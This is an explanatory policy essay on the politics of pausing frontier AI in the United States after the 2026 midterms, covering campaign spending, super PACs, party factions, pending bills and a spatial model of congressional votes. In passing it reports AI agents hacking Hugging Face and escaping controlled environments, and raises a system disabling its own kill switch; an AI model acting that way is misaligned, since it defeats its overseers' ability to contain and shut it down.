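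Campaigns still treated data centers as an issue that could win votes. MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) reports that campaigns and outside groups spent more than $45 million on ads mentioning data centers between January and early September. According to Climate Power's memo, the total reached $311 million in 137 races by the end of the campaign, and Democrats accounted for $234 million of it. Both counts use data from the ad-tracking firm AdImpact. They may not cover the same races, but most of the money was probably spent in the last two months.

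Some politicians changed position under this pressure. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had said his state would be the "epicenter of AI development", then announced it would stop issuing permits for data centers. He lost to Gina Hinojosa, who called his halt a pause "in name only" and promised a moratorium on construction. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown spent millions on ads calling Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers", according to Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026), and Brown won. These races show that candidates will run against data centers in Republican states, but neither race was about whether to stop developing AI.

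### Candidates who called for a pause

William Lawrence, a Democrat, built his campaign in Michigan's 7th district on opposition to local data centers and also called for a pause on AI development. He won a hard primary and then a battleground House race. Like the exit poll, his victory is ambiguous evidence of support for a pause, because voters could have backed him for opposing a nearby data center without caring about the pause.

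Abdul El-Sayed, who won Michigan's open Senate seat, ran on proposals that included a ban on superintelligence. Sanders supported him early, while the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, backed his main primary opponent. His rivals heavily outspent him in both the primary and the general election. Jocelyn Benson, a more moderate Democrat running for governor on the same ballot, won by nearly 11 points, almost four more than El-Sayed, according to an Associated Press analysis carried by Boston 25 News. That puts his margin at about seven points.

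The four-point gap doesn't measure the effect of his position on AI, because El-Sayed ran as a progressive on many subjects, he and Benson faced different opponents, and voters often cross party lines more readily for a governor than for a senator. His win does show that a candidate can support a superintelligence ban and carry a swing state comfortably in a good year for his party. His margin was close to that of David Crowley, a moderate who won the governor's race in neighboring Wisconsin by about eight points.

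Moderates have much stronger evidence that they can win in conservative places. In *Moderate Democrats increase their numbers and clout in new Congress*, Jimison and Diaz credit moderates with most of the seats that gave Democrats their majorities, including Senate seats in Kansas, Iowa and South Carolina. Rebecca Cooke, a self-described moderate, took a Republican House district in western Wisconsin and wants to proceed "incrementally". Lawrence and Cooke both won difficult Midwestern districts with very different messages, so neither victory shows that the candidate's message was responsible.

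A Democratic landslide makes it especially hard to tell whether backing an AI pause helped candidates. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 48% of people who had voted or planned to vote said they were voting against President Trump, and 25% said they were voting for him. About two-thirds of voters in the AP Voter Poll said his policies had made the economy worse, and roughly eight in 10 of those supported Democrats. A national swing like this helps Democrats who have never mentioned AI as well as those who want a pause. To isolate the effect of a candidate's position on AI, researchers would need many pairs of candidates in similar districts who differed on AI but agreed on most other issues. Very few candidates ran on a pause, and the best-known ones were progressives in a Democratic year. A Republican who backed a pause and outperformed other Republicans would be more informative.

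In the Talking Points Memo survey, 48% of Americans who opposed data centers intended to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. Opposition remained associated with voting Democratic after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. This supports the view that the issue helped Democrats, but the survey can't establish which caused the other. Voters who had already turned against Trump may have turned against data centers because he promoted them.

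### The money on each side

Most of the organized spending on AI came through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest on the industry's side was Leading the Future, launched in August 2025. Its donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It spends through a Democratic arm, Think Big, and a Republican arm, American Mission. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates to Congress* (2026) describes the group's aim as a single, national approach to AI regulation. The group's main opponent was Public First, which favors stricter oversight and gets much of its money from Anthropic.

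Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* drew on Federal Election Commission records during the campaign. It put donations at $125 million for Leading the Future and $80 million for Public First Action, half of the latter from Anthropic. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg story, gives post-election spending totals, though Public First's is the group's own figure. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reports that Guardrails Alliance, a smaller group that opposes candidates backed by the AI industry, spent more than $1 million against a California Democrat and a Montana Republican, who both lost.

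| Group | Aim | Raised or pledged | Spent | Candidates elected | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | One national framework with light regulation | $125 million | At least $54 million | 41 of 48 | Scripps News, NDTV Profit |
| Public First | Stricter regulation | $80 million | More than $63 million | 10 of 17 | Scripps News, NDTV Profit |
| Meta's committees | Influence over state-level contests | $65 million | – | – | Los Angeles Times |
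| Guardrails Alliance | Stronger safeguards | – | More than $1 million | – | UA.News |

Leading the Future's record looks better than Public First's mainly because it supported many candidates in safe seats. It lost most of its competitive races, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, which summarizes reporting by WIRED. Its worst defeat was in South Carolina, where it spent more than $4.1 million supporting the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. Money given to a safe incumbent can still buy access, which is most useful to a group that wants to block or weaken bills.

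Neither network was large by the standards of the election. Elon Musk alone spent more than $445 million, and the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC spent $166 million. Leading the Future borrowed a tactic from the 2024 crypto campaign and planned ads about jobs or immigration that might not mention AI. The success of such ads is evidence that money can help a candidate, but not that voters agree with the donors about AI.

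### The Alex Bores primary

Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member and former employee of the data company Palantir, was the architect of the state's AI regulation law, the RAISE Act. He became Leading the Future's first major target when he ran in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan.

By early June the group had spent $5.7 million on ads against Bores, about four times what it had spent on the candidate it supported most heavily, according to a Demand Progress tracker based on federal filings and described in Common Dreams' *Watchdog's Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered With AI Industry's Dark Money*. It ultimately spent about $8 million against him, out of $27.4 million on all primaries. Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Bores lost the June primary and blamed AI "oligarchs".

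Public First spent nearly twice as much helping Bores as Leading the Future spent attacking him, so he wasn't simply outspent. Attack ads may have more effect per dollar than supportive ones, and Bores might have lost by more without Public First's $15 million. He might also have lost if neither group had spent anything. One primary isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations, but other politicians could easily read the result as a warning against opposing the industry.

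The attackers lost support because of the attack. After the primary, OpenAI employees protested so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation, NDTV Profit reports. Ron Conway, the only named Democratic funder, said he would not give again. The defeat also mobilized AI safety advocates, and in November Public First helped elect two other politicians who wrote state AI laws, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado.

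### What the spending punished

Bores had regulated AI companies without trying to stop them from developing AI. His defeat is therefore evidence about the risk of supporting regulation, and supporting a pause could be riskier. But Leading the Future didn't oppose everyone who wanted binding rules. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that in May the group was supporting Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. In June he introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits and create an emergency suspension power. The group chose him before he introduced the bill, so it didn't necessarily approve of those provisions.

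Leading the Future said it backed candidates who opposed a "patchwork" of state AI rules, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* (2026). Bores had written one of the most important of those state laws, while Obernolte was working on a federal one. The main dispute between the two networks was over preemption, or whether federal law should override state AI laws. A candidate's position on preemption explains Leading the Future's choices better than support for regulation in general does. However, the candidates it backed didn't always oppose state rules. The group spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the governorship of Florida, and he then came out in favor of state AI regulations.

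The 2026 campaign barely tested whether donors would punish candidates for supporting a pause. Sanders and Casar introduced their bill in late September, after nearly all the primaries, and Leading the Future had spent about half its money on primaries. The widely reported accounts of its spending don't mention any candidate it attacked for backing a pause. El-Sayed's opponents outspent him, but the Associated Press doesn't attribute that to AI groups.

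Supporters of a pause also had no large funder. Public First wants stricter rules for the AI industry, but its biggest donor is part of that industry, and NDTV Profit describes both networks as unabashed promoters of AI. Progressives lead the campaign for a pause in Congress, yet Public First helped Representative Valerie Foushee narrowly defeat a progressive challenger in North Carolina. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, expects members of Congress to fear voters on AI more than they fear the industry's money. That may be true of safety rules, which most voters favor even when a ban is also an option. Members who vote for a pause would take a greater risk, since Leading the Future plans to keep spending in 2028 and Public First has not promised to protect them.

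## Where the factions of each party stand

Nearly all the politicians known to support a legal halt to AI development are progressives. Most other Democrats who have written AI bills want audits, shutdown switches or standards instead, and a few oppose any slowdown. Republicans mostly favor light regulation. Some Republican populists attack AI companies as harshly as Sanders does, but they usually propose measures other than a pause.

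### Party lines and the exceptions to them

In June 2026, the Washington news outlet NOTUS published one of the most systematic attempts to record what members of Congress think about AI. Anusha Mathur, an editor there, collected public statements and bills from as many members as possible and classified each member as critical of AI, positive about it, or mixed. She generally labeled members critical if they had sponsored more safeguards or spoken skeptically about AI, and positive if they had advocated deregulation. She then emailed every member to ask whether the label was right. Ten gave interviews, another 38 sent statements, and she changed some labels in response.

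Mathur found enough material to classify 134 Democrats, 118 Republicans and three independents. (These figures add up to 255, but NOTUS gives the total as 256.) Nearly 70% of the Republicans were positive and fewer than 15% were critical. Among the Democrats, nearly 60% were critical and fewer than 15% were positive. She concluded that views in Congress now largely follow party lines. As recently as 2024, all 24 members of a House task force, half from each party, endorsed the same 85 recommendations on AI.

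The database leaves out about half of Congress because Mathur could classify only members who had said or done something about AI. The missing members may hold weaker or less partisan views. She also calls her method inherently subjective. The breadth of the "critical" label is a bigger problem for estimating support for a pause, since a Democrat who only wanted to preserve state AI laws could get the same label as Sanders.

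Mathur had first classed about a dozen more Democrats as critical, but their staff called and wrote to say that the word oversimplified their views. Representative Dave Min of California, for example, had warned of "a revolution on our hands" if Congress failed to prepare for AI. When Mathur contacted him, he sent a statement that also praised the innovation AI was unleashing, and she moved him to the mixed group. The only Republican office to request a change wanted its member classed as more positive. Democrats who object to being called critical of AI are unlikely to be early supporters of a bill to halt it.

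In its own scorecard, Newsweek rates every member on public statements and legislative history, giving skeptics low scores. According to *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026), Sanders scores 1.3 out of 5, and the Democratic senators Raphael Warnock and Richard Blumenthal score 1.7 and just under 2. The Republicans Josh Hawley and Roger Marshall score slightly higher, at 2 and 2.3. But the ratings cover five subjects, from national security to energy, so two senators can get similar scores for different reasons.

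Other journalists have emphasized divisions inside the parties. Touchberry (2026), in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, describes lawmakers as "all over the map" even within their own parties. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* advises readers not to expect clean Republican and Democratic platforms. These accounts are compatible with the NOTUS result, which describes where most members of each party stand. Among the members Mathur classified, up to 17 Republicans could still be critical and up to 20 Democrats positive, enough for many news stories about unusual alliances. Axios also drew its examples partly from governors and activists, whom NOTUS didn't count.

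Democrats disagree about whether to halt the development of more capable models, while Republicans are still arguing about how far to regulate it. Axios describes conservative activists protesting against data centers and Casar looking for common ground with libertarian Republicans on AI surveillance, but neither example involves limits on developing more capable models.

No published survey appears to have asked members of Congress, state legislators or local officials whether they would support a pause. An anonymous survey would be especially useful, because politicians who fear AI donors have reason to hide support for a pause, and those who fear angry voters have reason to hide opposition.

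### Progressives who want a pause or a ban

Sanders bases his case for a pause on what AI executives have admitted. He told reporters in September that if they acknowledge they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. Roll Call reports that he fears a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic, and also worries about democratic institutions and the financial system. In early December he called AI a national emergency and said he would revive his bill when the new Congress meets in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

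Sanders also has economic objections, which would remain even if companies could make their systems safe. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reports that he said at a rally in May that the function of AI and robotics was to replace human labor. In June he proposed a sovereign wealth fund that would give the federal government a 50% stake in the major AI firms and seats on their boards. He argues that the public deserves a share because its art, writing and social media posts went into building AI, according to Mollenkamp's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress*. The fund would be hard to combine with a pause, because a government that owned half of these companies and used the dividends to pay for Medicare would lose money every time it stopped them from developing a new model.

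Casar presents the ban mainly as a matter of national security. He compares superintelligence to a superweapon, and says that letting companies set limits based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". He also says he is excited about AI's potential for medical breakthroughs. In an NPR interview on September 14, he claimed "incredible support" from colleagues, without naming any, for a bill whose text he had not yet released (WYSO's *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development* (2026)). When the sponsors released the text, the supporters the Associated Press quoted were AI researchers and engineers, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI's Safety Systems team (Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026)).

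Casar's wider agenda is about the cost of living and corporate power. He wants to abolish super PACs and ban "surveillance pricing", in which companies use AI and personal data to set a different price for each customer. According to Straight Arrow News' *Populists on the left and right see AI as a threat*, he told Politico that consultants were advising candidates to avoid the subject of AI altogether so that an industry super PAC wouldn't spend millions against them. If he is right, some members who would support a pause are keeping quiet about it.

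Yassamin Ansari, who helped introduce the House bill, wrote after the election that a pause, regulation and a superintelligence ban should be at the top of the Democratic agenda "on day 1", The Standard reports. In the Senate, Sanders will probably gain an ally in Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan, who campaigned for a superintelligence ban.

Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez is often grouped with these members, but her best-known proposal is a moratorium on building data centers. She leads the House version, and at a congressional hearing she held up jars of brown water from a Georgia county where Meta had built a data center. When Axios asked about Sanders's call to halt the technology itself, her chief of staff declined to comment (Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*). The pollution she objects to is a reason to regulate or stop construction, but a company could meet her demands about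 water and still train larger models.

Ro Khanna, whose district is in Silicon Valley, has moved toward the progressive position on data centers without adopting all of it. In May he still declined to support a moratorium. By late summer he supported a pause on construction in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin, where he said companies had forced data centers on communities. When Axios asked about Sanders's plan, he didn't answer directly but said AI must follow the principles of Pope Leo's first encyclical.

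Khanna's main proposal on frontier AI is an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". He is the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies the Chinese Communist Party, which gives the idea some weight. Such an agreement wouldn't stop either country from developing AI, but it could make a later pause more practical because each government would already have some way to check what the other's companies were doing. Khanna also wants to hire a million Americans for public works and technical training, as protection against automation.

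Other prominent critics of the AI industry support measures that would not pause AI development. Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed taxing AI companies and data centers. Raphael Warnock, also a Democratic senator, supports a data-center moratorium in Georgia, with exemptions for projects that don't raise utility bills, pollute the area or depend on secret agreements and special deals.

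### Democrats who prefer rules to a halt

Lori Trahan of Massachusetts is the main Democratic author of the Frontier Act, which she and the Republican Jay Obernolte released as a draft in June and introduced in July. The bill's audit requirements would depend on a company's revenue and resources. A new under secretary of commerce would license independent organizations to assess the companies. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Trahan said the framework would address the risks "without smothering American innovation".

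The draft angered other Democrats because it would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. A commission of House Democrats led by Ted Lieu, Josh Gottheimer and Valerie Foushee refused to support it, saying it did "not meet the enormity of the moment". The AFL-CIO labor federation and the American Civil Liberties Union opposed it too. Lieu told reporters that he shared Trahan's sense of urgency but that Congress had to build a consensus first. The Democrats disagreed about overriding state laws and how to negotiate. Trahan's bill would let the government stop a dangerous developer, which goes further than some of her critics' proposals.

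Lieu's own AI Kill Switch Act, written with the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of advanced systems to maintain a way to suspend them or shut them down. It complements the Frontier Act, since an order to suspend a system is of little use if the company cannot reliably turn it off. Gottheimer's bill with the Republican Mike Lawler covers AI agents, systems that carry out tasks without constant supervision. Organizations could use its voluntary guidelines to track agents, verify who built them and monitor their actions.

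All three bills are based on the assumption that companies will keep building more capable models. Their sponsors want to catch a dangerous system or stop it quickly, whereas Sanders wants to prevent companies from building it. The difference matters most if, as Sanders fears, a system could become uncontrollable before anyone noticed the danger, because a kill switch offers little protection against a system that can disable it.

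Some Democrats oppose any slowdown. Representative Sam Liccardo of California agrees that job losses and electricity bills are real problems, but thinks Congress should use the AI boom to solve them. *Congress Shouldn't Stop AI Innovation* (Liccardo, 2026) proposes giving companies faster permits and grid connections if they pay for the extra power and grid improvements they need. Employers would also get tax credits for training workers. Liccardo says policymakers should "grab the steering wheel" rather than brake or accelerate.

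The centrist Democratic think tank Third Way had taken a similar line in July 2025. Its memo to lawmakers, *An AI Agenda for a New Era* (Sexton, 2025), calls regulating AI in order to slow it "a fool's errand". Sexton also rejects government inaction. He takes the danger of rogue AI seriously and would give the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency more resources to counter it. He would also help companies protect their models from foreign spies. He opposes licensing systems that protect established companies from new competitors, so he would probably object to the charters in the Sanders–Casar bill as well as the pause.

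Both men wrote before OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 and before industry leaders called for a slowdown in September, and either event could have changed their minds. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia was blunter, calling the data-center moratorium "idiocy" at an Axios event in the spring (Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift*). His draft bill would require large platforms to accept the AI agents users choose and would place legal duties on those agents, such as protecting personal data.

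### Democratic leaders and the 2028 candidates

On September 14, House Minority Leader Hakeem Jeffries came close to endorsing a slowdown. He called on Congress to act immediately, in line with what leading AI figures were saying about "slowing things down", according to WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026). Two days earlier, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had urged a slower pace of development. Jeffries didn't specify a bill, and his statement was broad enough for a member who wanted only audits to agree with it.

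In June, Lieu said his commission would have a framework ready for Jeffries by the end of the year. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Lieu, who is also vice chair of the House Democratic caucus, has privately asked party leaders to create a bipartisan select committee on AI. These plans give the centrists an advantage over Casar and Ansari, because the leadership will already have a milder proposal when the new Congress begins.

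The party's potential presidential candidates have been even more careful. Shortly before Sanders announced his bill, Axios asked nearly 20 of them whether they supported his call for AI companies to "stop building machines that humans cannot control". Only one answered directly, and none endorsed the idea. About half didn't respond, including Kamala Harris, Gavin Newsom and Pete Buttigieg. Almost nobody criticized Sanders either. Rahm Emanuel, the former mayor of Chicago, came closest when he said "A pause is fine — but then what?" His suggestions for how the government should use the extra time were about energy infrastructure rather than AI safety.

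Most of the candidates who did respond talked about data centers instead. Senators Chris Van Hollen and Cory Booker pointed to a bill that would make the centers pay their own energy costs. Senator Mark Kelly's spokesperson said communities that didn't want data centers shouldn't have them. By late September, some governors had turned to AI safety. Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate AI, and Newsom ordered faster implementation of a California law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies.

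Adam Carlson, a progressive pollster, thinks the candidates are making a strategic mistake by waiting. He told Axios that Vice President JD Vance could embrace a data-center moratorium first and make any Democrat who followed look slow. But the candidates have reason to wait. A promise to halt AI would be hard to withdraw, and by 2028 voters could be more worried about China or more dependent on AI at work. The candidates' silence suggests that they consider a pause risky to endorse, but it doesn't show how many would sign one as president.

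### The White House and Republican leaders

President Trump opposes slowing AI because he sees it as an enormous source of growth and a contest with China. He told the United Nations in September that he wouldn't stifle something "bigger than the Industrial Revolution". On social media he called the idea that AI would take over and destroy humanity a "hoax", and asked when business leaders had ever wanted regulation that would bankrupt them. Sanders thinks Trump mainly worries about the economic effects of a slowdown.

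At the United Nations, Trump also promised to encourage superintelligence and "not rein it in". He had just announced that the government would use "super intelligence" as its new name for AI in general, and Common Dreams reports that he seemed unaware of the term's technical meaning. His promise may therefore not have been a direct rejection of the Sanders–Casar ban. It is good evidence that he wants AI to grow, but much weaker evidence that he has considered whether anyone should build a system more capable than people.

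Trump does accept some federal action, and he is evidently willing to impose costs on the industry as long as they don't hold back development. In September he signed a voluntary accord with the leading companies that provides for internal and external auditors to assess safety, and he encourages what he calls "self-policing". In the legislative framework he sent Congress in March, he asked it to protect children, prevent AI from driving up electricity costs and respect intellectual property. According to Newsweek, he would have signed a bill from Senator Jon Husted of Ohio that made technology companies pay for the power their data centers need. He also said he was interested in giving the public a stake in AI companies, an idea close to Sanders's wealth fund.

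House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a pause in September, saying "We cannot have a moratorium on the development of AI" and that companies were free to slow down without the government telling them to. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, opposes "any form of preventing innovation" and wants federal law to override what he considers bad local policies. Senate Majority Leader John Thune's position is less clear. WLRN lists him with Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar and Republican Senator Ted Cruz as sponsors of plans to revive an AI safety bill.

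Cruz is better known for trying to remove regulations. His SANDBOX Act would let AI companies apply for waivers from existing federal rules, so they could test products without following rules written before the technology existed. He also wants to preempt state AI laws, because he thinks 50 sets of rules could strangle American companies before they could compete globally. Many Republicans share his general view. Representative Tom McClintock of California told NOTUS that AI could greatly improve life for everyone and that "the less government is involved in this, the better". But none of the Republicans Mathur spoke to opposed all regulation.

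### Republicans who want rules

Obernolte, Moran and Lawler accept the case for federal safety rules but haven't proposed a general halt. Their Democratic coauthors needed them because Republicans controlled both chambers in 2026, and Obernolte obtained preemption in return for his support. Their concerns grew after the summer's accidents. In September, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up work on AI oversight bills, citing agents that had escaped controlled environments (ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*).

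Hawley belongs to a more combative group. Besides the testing bill he wrote with Blumenthal, he wants companies that design AI agents recklessly to pay for the harm those agents cause, and he wants prosecutors to be able to charge companies that fail to prevent crimes they know their agents can commit. "At the end of the day, they're a product," he said at a hearing on September 30. Asked about warnings of human extinction, he said he didn't know whether they were accurate, and he complained that executives talked about the end of the world while avoiding responsibility for ordinary damage, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*.

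Hawley's distrust of AI companies leads him to oppose some measures that advocates of a pause might welcome. He rejects an antitrust exemption that would let the companies work together because he expects them to collude, but they might need that exemption to slow down jointly. He also opposes federal ownership of AI companies, though he is open to taxing them for the benefit of workers.

Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, wants the president to confront the AI industry. In May he joined more than 60 Trump allies in signing a letter from the conservative group Humans First that asked for mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful systems before release. This proposal is close to the permanent approval system in the Sanders–Casar bill, without the initial pause. Bannon and Sanders both called for restrictions on AI when they spoke separately at a conference in September.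 But people familiar with the administration told Axios that Humans First had no influence in the White House, so the letter is better evidence of discontent among Trump's supporters than of a change in his policy.

Religious conservatives also object on theological grounds, which progressives rarely do. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI, says evangelicals are concerned that God gave people a special place on Earth and that nothing should supersede them. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's podcast, calls the attempt to create something greater than the human mind "blasphemous" (Woolf, in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*). This argument supports a permanent ban more clearly than a temporary pause, since better safety rules wouldn't resolve the objection.

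Few of the conservatives who share these worries go that far. In 2025 a group of Christian ministers urged the White House to be cautious but wrote that they did "not want to see the AI revolution slowing". Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator who fought the proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, told Woolf that she wanted Texas to keep regulating lightly while protecting children. Hawley, Bannon and 17 Republican governors also opposed the moratorium. Their campaign succeeded because it united people who wanted strict rules with people who only wanted states to decide, and a vote on a national pause would divide the two groups again.

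### Which Republicans would slow AI down

On December 4, the Associated Press reported that some Republicans had joined Democrats in introducing proposals to slow AI development, but it did not name the Republicans or the proposals (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026)). The table lists the Republicans whose public positions best fit AP's description.

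| Republican | Proposal | What it could slow or stop | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sen. Josh Hawley (Missouri) | National data-center moratorium | Growth in computing power | Newsweek |
| Sen. Roger Marshall (Kansas) | Local data-center moratoriums | Construction where communities object | Newsweek |
| Mike Rogers (Senate nominee, Michigan) | One-year moratorium on new data centers | Construction | Axios |
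| Stacy Garrity (nominee for governor, Pennsylvania) | Pause on data centers | Construction | Axios |
| Rep. Jay Obernolte (California) | Emergency suspension power in the Frontier Act | One company's development, after an imminent catastrophic risk | WLRN |
| Rep. Nathaniel Moran (Texas) | AI Kill Switch Act | A system that someone decides to shut down | WLRN |
| Steve Bannon | Mandatory testing and approval | Release of the most powerful systems | Straight Arrow News |

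None of them has proposed a general halt to developing frontier AI. Hawley comes closest, because the national halt to data-center construction he called for in November would slow that development indirectly. He urged Senate Republicans to act before they lost their majority. Newsweek describes the call as a response to the party's defeats, and Hawley's earlier bill on data centers was meant to protect households from higher electricity bills. If companies found a way to power their data centers without raising anyone's costs, he might lose interest in the halt.

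Marshall's position is narrower still. He said in July that he would "certainly support" local moratoriums because people in Kansas were "on fire" about data centers, but local moratoriums would leave companies free to build elsewhere. Matt Hasan, an economist who spoke to Newsweek, distinguishes a coalition that demands accountability from one "prepared to halt construction nationally". Demands for accountability are even weaker evidence of support for a pause on AI itself. A sponsor looking for Republican votes could reasonably approach Obernolte about suspension powers or Hawley about data centers, but nothing in their records suggests that either would vote for the Sanders–Casar bill.

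### The argument about China

The most common objection to a pause is that China would benefit from it, but politicians who use this argument disagree about what the United States would lose. Trump sees AI as a race with a single winner. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he said in September, and he claimed that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot". Johnson warns that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge and damage national security. Cruz worries about ideology because he expects the winning nation's values to dominate AI. Representative Andy Barr of Kentucky told NOTUS that both economic competitiveness and security were at stake.

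Liccardo and Sexton also argue that an American slowdown would be futile. Liccardo writes that "no amount of regulation will stop AI development" and that slowing innovation would let China write the rules for the next century. Sexton says the success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek showed that China would readily fill the gap. If they are right, a unilateral pause would reduce American influence over AI without making anyone safer, which should trouble even people who care only about preventing human extinction.

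Casar replies that nobody can win this kind of race, because the finish line is at the edge of a cliff. If superintelligence would escape human control no matter who built it, the country that built it first would gain nothing. This answers Trump and Cruz, who assume that the winner would control the AI it built. It is a weaker answer to Johnson, since AI well short of superintelligence could still be valuable to an army, and the Sanders–Casar pause would stop American companies from developing such AI too.

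The sponsors also reply that the United States can negotiate. Their bill would require the new AI department to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. Sanders points out that Ronald Reagan, whom he calls an "arch-conservative", negotiated a nuclear treaty with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. But Reagan signed that treaty in 1987, after the United States had deployed new missiles in Europe, so the example supports talks with a rival more clearly than it supports stopping first. Inspectors could also count missiles, whereas the two governments would need a way to verify what each other's AI developers were training.

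When NPR's Leila Fadel objected that the bill would not regulate anything outside the United States, Casar replied that adopting domestic rules first would show the country was serious about reaching an agreement. He also said Chinese developers train their models on American ones, so strong American rules, combined with export controls, would slow AI everywhere.

That second reason contradicts Sexton's claim that China would fill the gap. If Chinese companies depend heavily on copying American models, a pause would leave them without newer ones to copy. But they could still catch up with existing models, so the American lead could shrink even as progress slowed in both countries. A legislator who mainly feared superintelligence might accept a smaller lead, but Johnson and Barr presumably would not.

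Other advocates of an agreement with China haven't endorsed a domestic halt. Khanna wants inspections and safety standards. Steinhauser has called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping, but he did not support the Sanders–Casar ban and asked for "a more measured approach". Casar has acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

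Congress could try to satisfy them with a pause that began only when China accepted the same limits. This would largely remove the objection to stopping alone, but the pause might never begin. It would also depend on a president willing to negotiate. At the United Nations, Trump denounced any "globalist scheme to control" AI, and he has claimed that Xi intends to do "absolutely nothing" to stand in AI's way. Sanders and Casar's bill could make an agreement the official aim of American policy, but Congress can't force a president to pursue one seriously.

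## Counting the votes a pause would need

A pause bill needs a different number of votes at each stage, so whether it passes depends on the few legislators near each threshold. Political scientists identify these legislators with a spatial model of voting, which places every member and policy on a line and assumes that members vote for whichever policy is closer to their own position.

### Legislators on a line

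Let 0 stand for no restriction on AI development and 10 for a permanent ban. A member's preferred policy is x, the status quo is q and the bill is b. If the bill is stricter than the status quo, a member exactly halfway between the two is indifferent, and everyone on the stricter side of that midpoint votes yes:

x > (q + b) / 2

Federal law puts almost no binding limits on developing frontier AI, so suppose q is 0. A bill at 8, roughly where the Sanders–Casar pause might fall, would win the votes of members above 4. A bill at 3, such as one requiring independent audits, would win the votes of members above 1.5. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has measured where members of Congress stand on this scale.

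In the model, members can vote for a pause without wanting one. Someone at 4.5 is 3.5 units from the bill at 8 and 4.5 units from the status quo, so they would vote yes despite preferring something much milder. Similarly, about two-thirds of poll respondents supported a pause when the only alternative was to oppose it.

Opponents can win that member back by proposing the audit bill as a substitute. The member's position, 4.5, is closer to the audit bill at 3 than to the pause at 8, so the member chooses the audits. Supporters of a pause therefore do best if the chamber votes only on their bill. House leaders can usually arrange this by limiting amendments, but it is harder in the Senate.

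### Finding the pivotal legislator

Keith Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics* (1998) combines the spatial model with the supermajorities that American lawmaking requires. If all 100 senators are lined up from the one who wants the least restriction to the one who wants the most, a bill that tightens the law gains votes starting from the strict end. To get 51 votes, it must win the 50th senator from the lenient end. To get the 60 votes that end debate, it must win the 41st, and to get the 67 that override a veto, it must win the 34th. In the House, counted the same way, it needs the 218th member for a majority and the 146th for an override.

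The pivotal member's position limits how strict a successful bill can be. When q is 0, a member at x accepts any bill below 2x. If the 41st senator were at 2, the Senate could end debate on a bill at 3 but not on one at 8. If the 34th senator were at 1, only bills below 2 could survive a veto. A pause at 8 can succeed only if the pivotal member at every stage is above 4.

The same formula applies to the president. A president at 1 would sign a bill at 1.5 and veto one at 3. The two-thirds threshold matters only for bills the president would veto.

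Krehbiel used the theory to explain gridlock, in which a policy survives even though a majority would like to change it. If nearly every member wanted at least some restriction on AI, the theory would predict that Congress would soon pass something mild, because nearly every member would prefer that to a status quo at the extreme end of the line. Congress hasn't done so. One possible reason is that the pivotal members are close to 0. Another is that committee chairs and party leaders can block a bill, which the basic theory leaves out.

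### The Congress that sits in January

Democrats will hold 260 House seats, their largest majority since 1990 (Los Angeles Times, *Democrat Jake Johnson wins Minnesota U.S. House district following recount*, 2026). Republicans have won 173, and two Louisiana districts hold runoffs on December 12. Republicans are the frontrunners in both (Alford, *‘LaPolitics’: Can Democrats win in the congressional runoffs?*, 2026). In the Senate, Democrats will have 56 seats to the Republicans' 44 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The Democrats' 56 include two independents who sit with them, one of them Sanders.

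The table shows who would be pivotal if every member voted and every Democrat were more supportive of a pause than every Republican.

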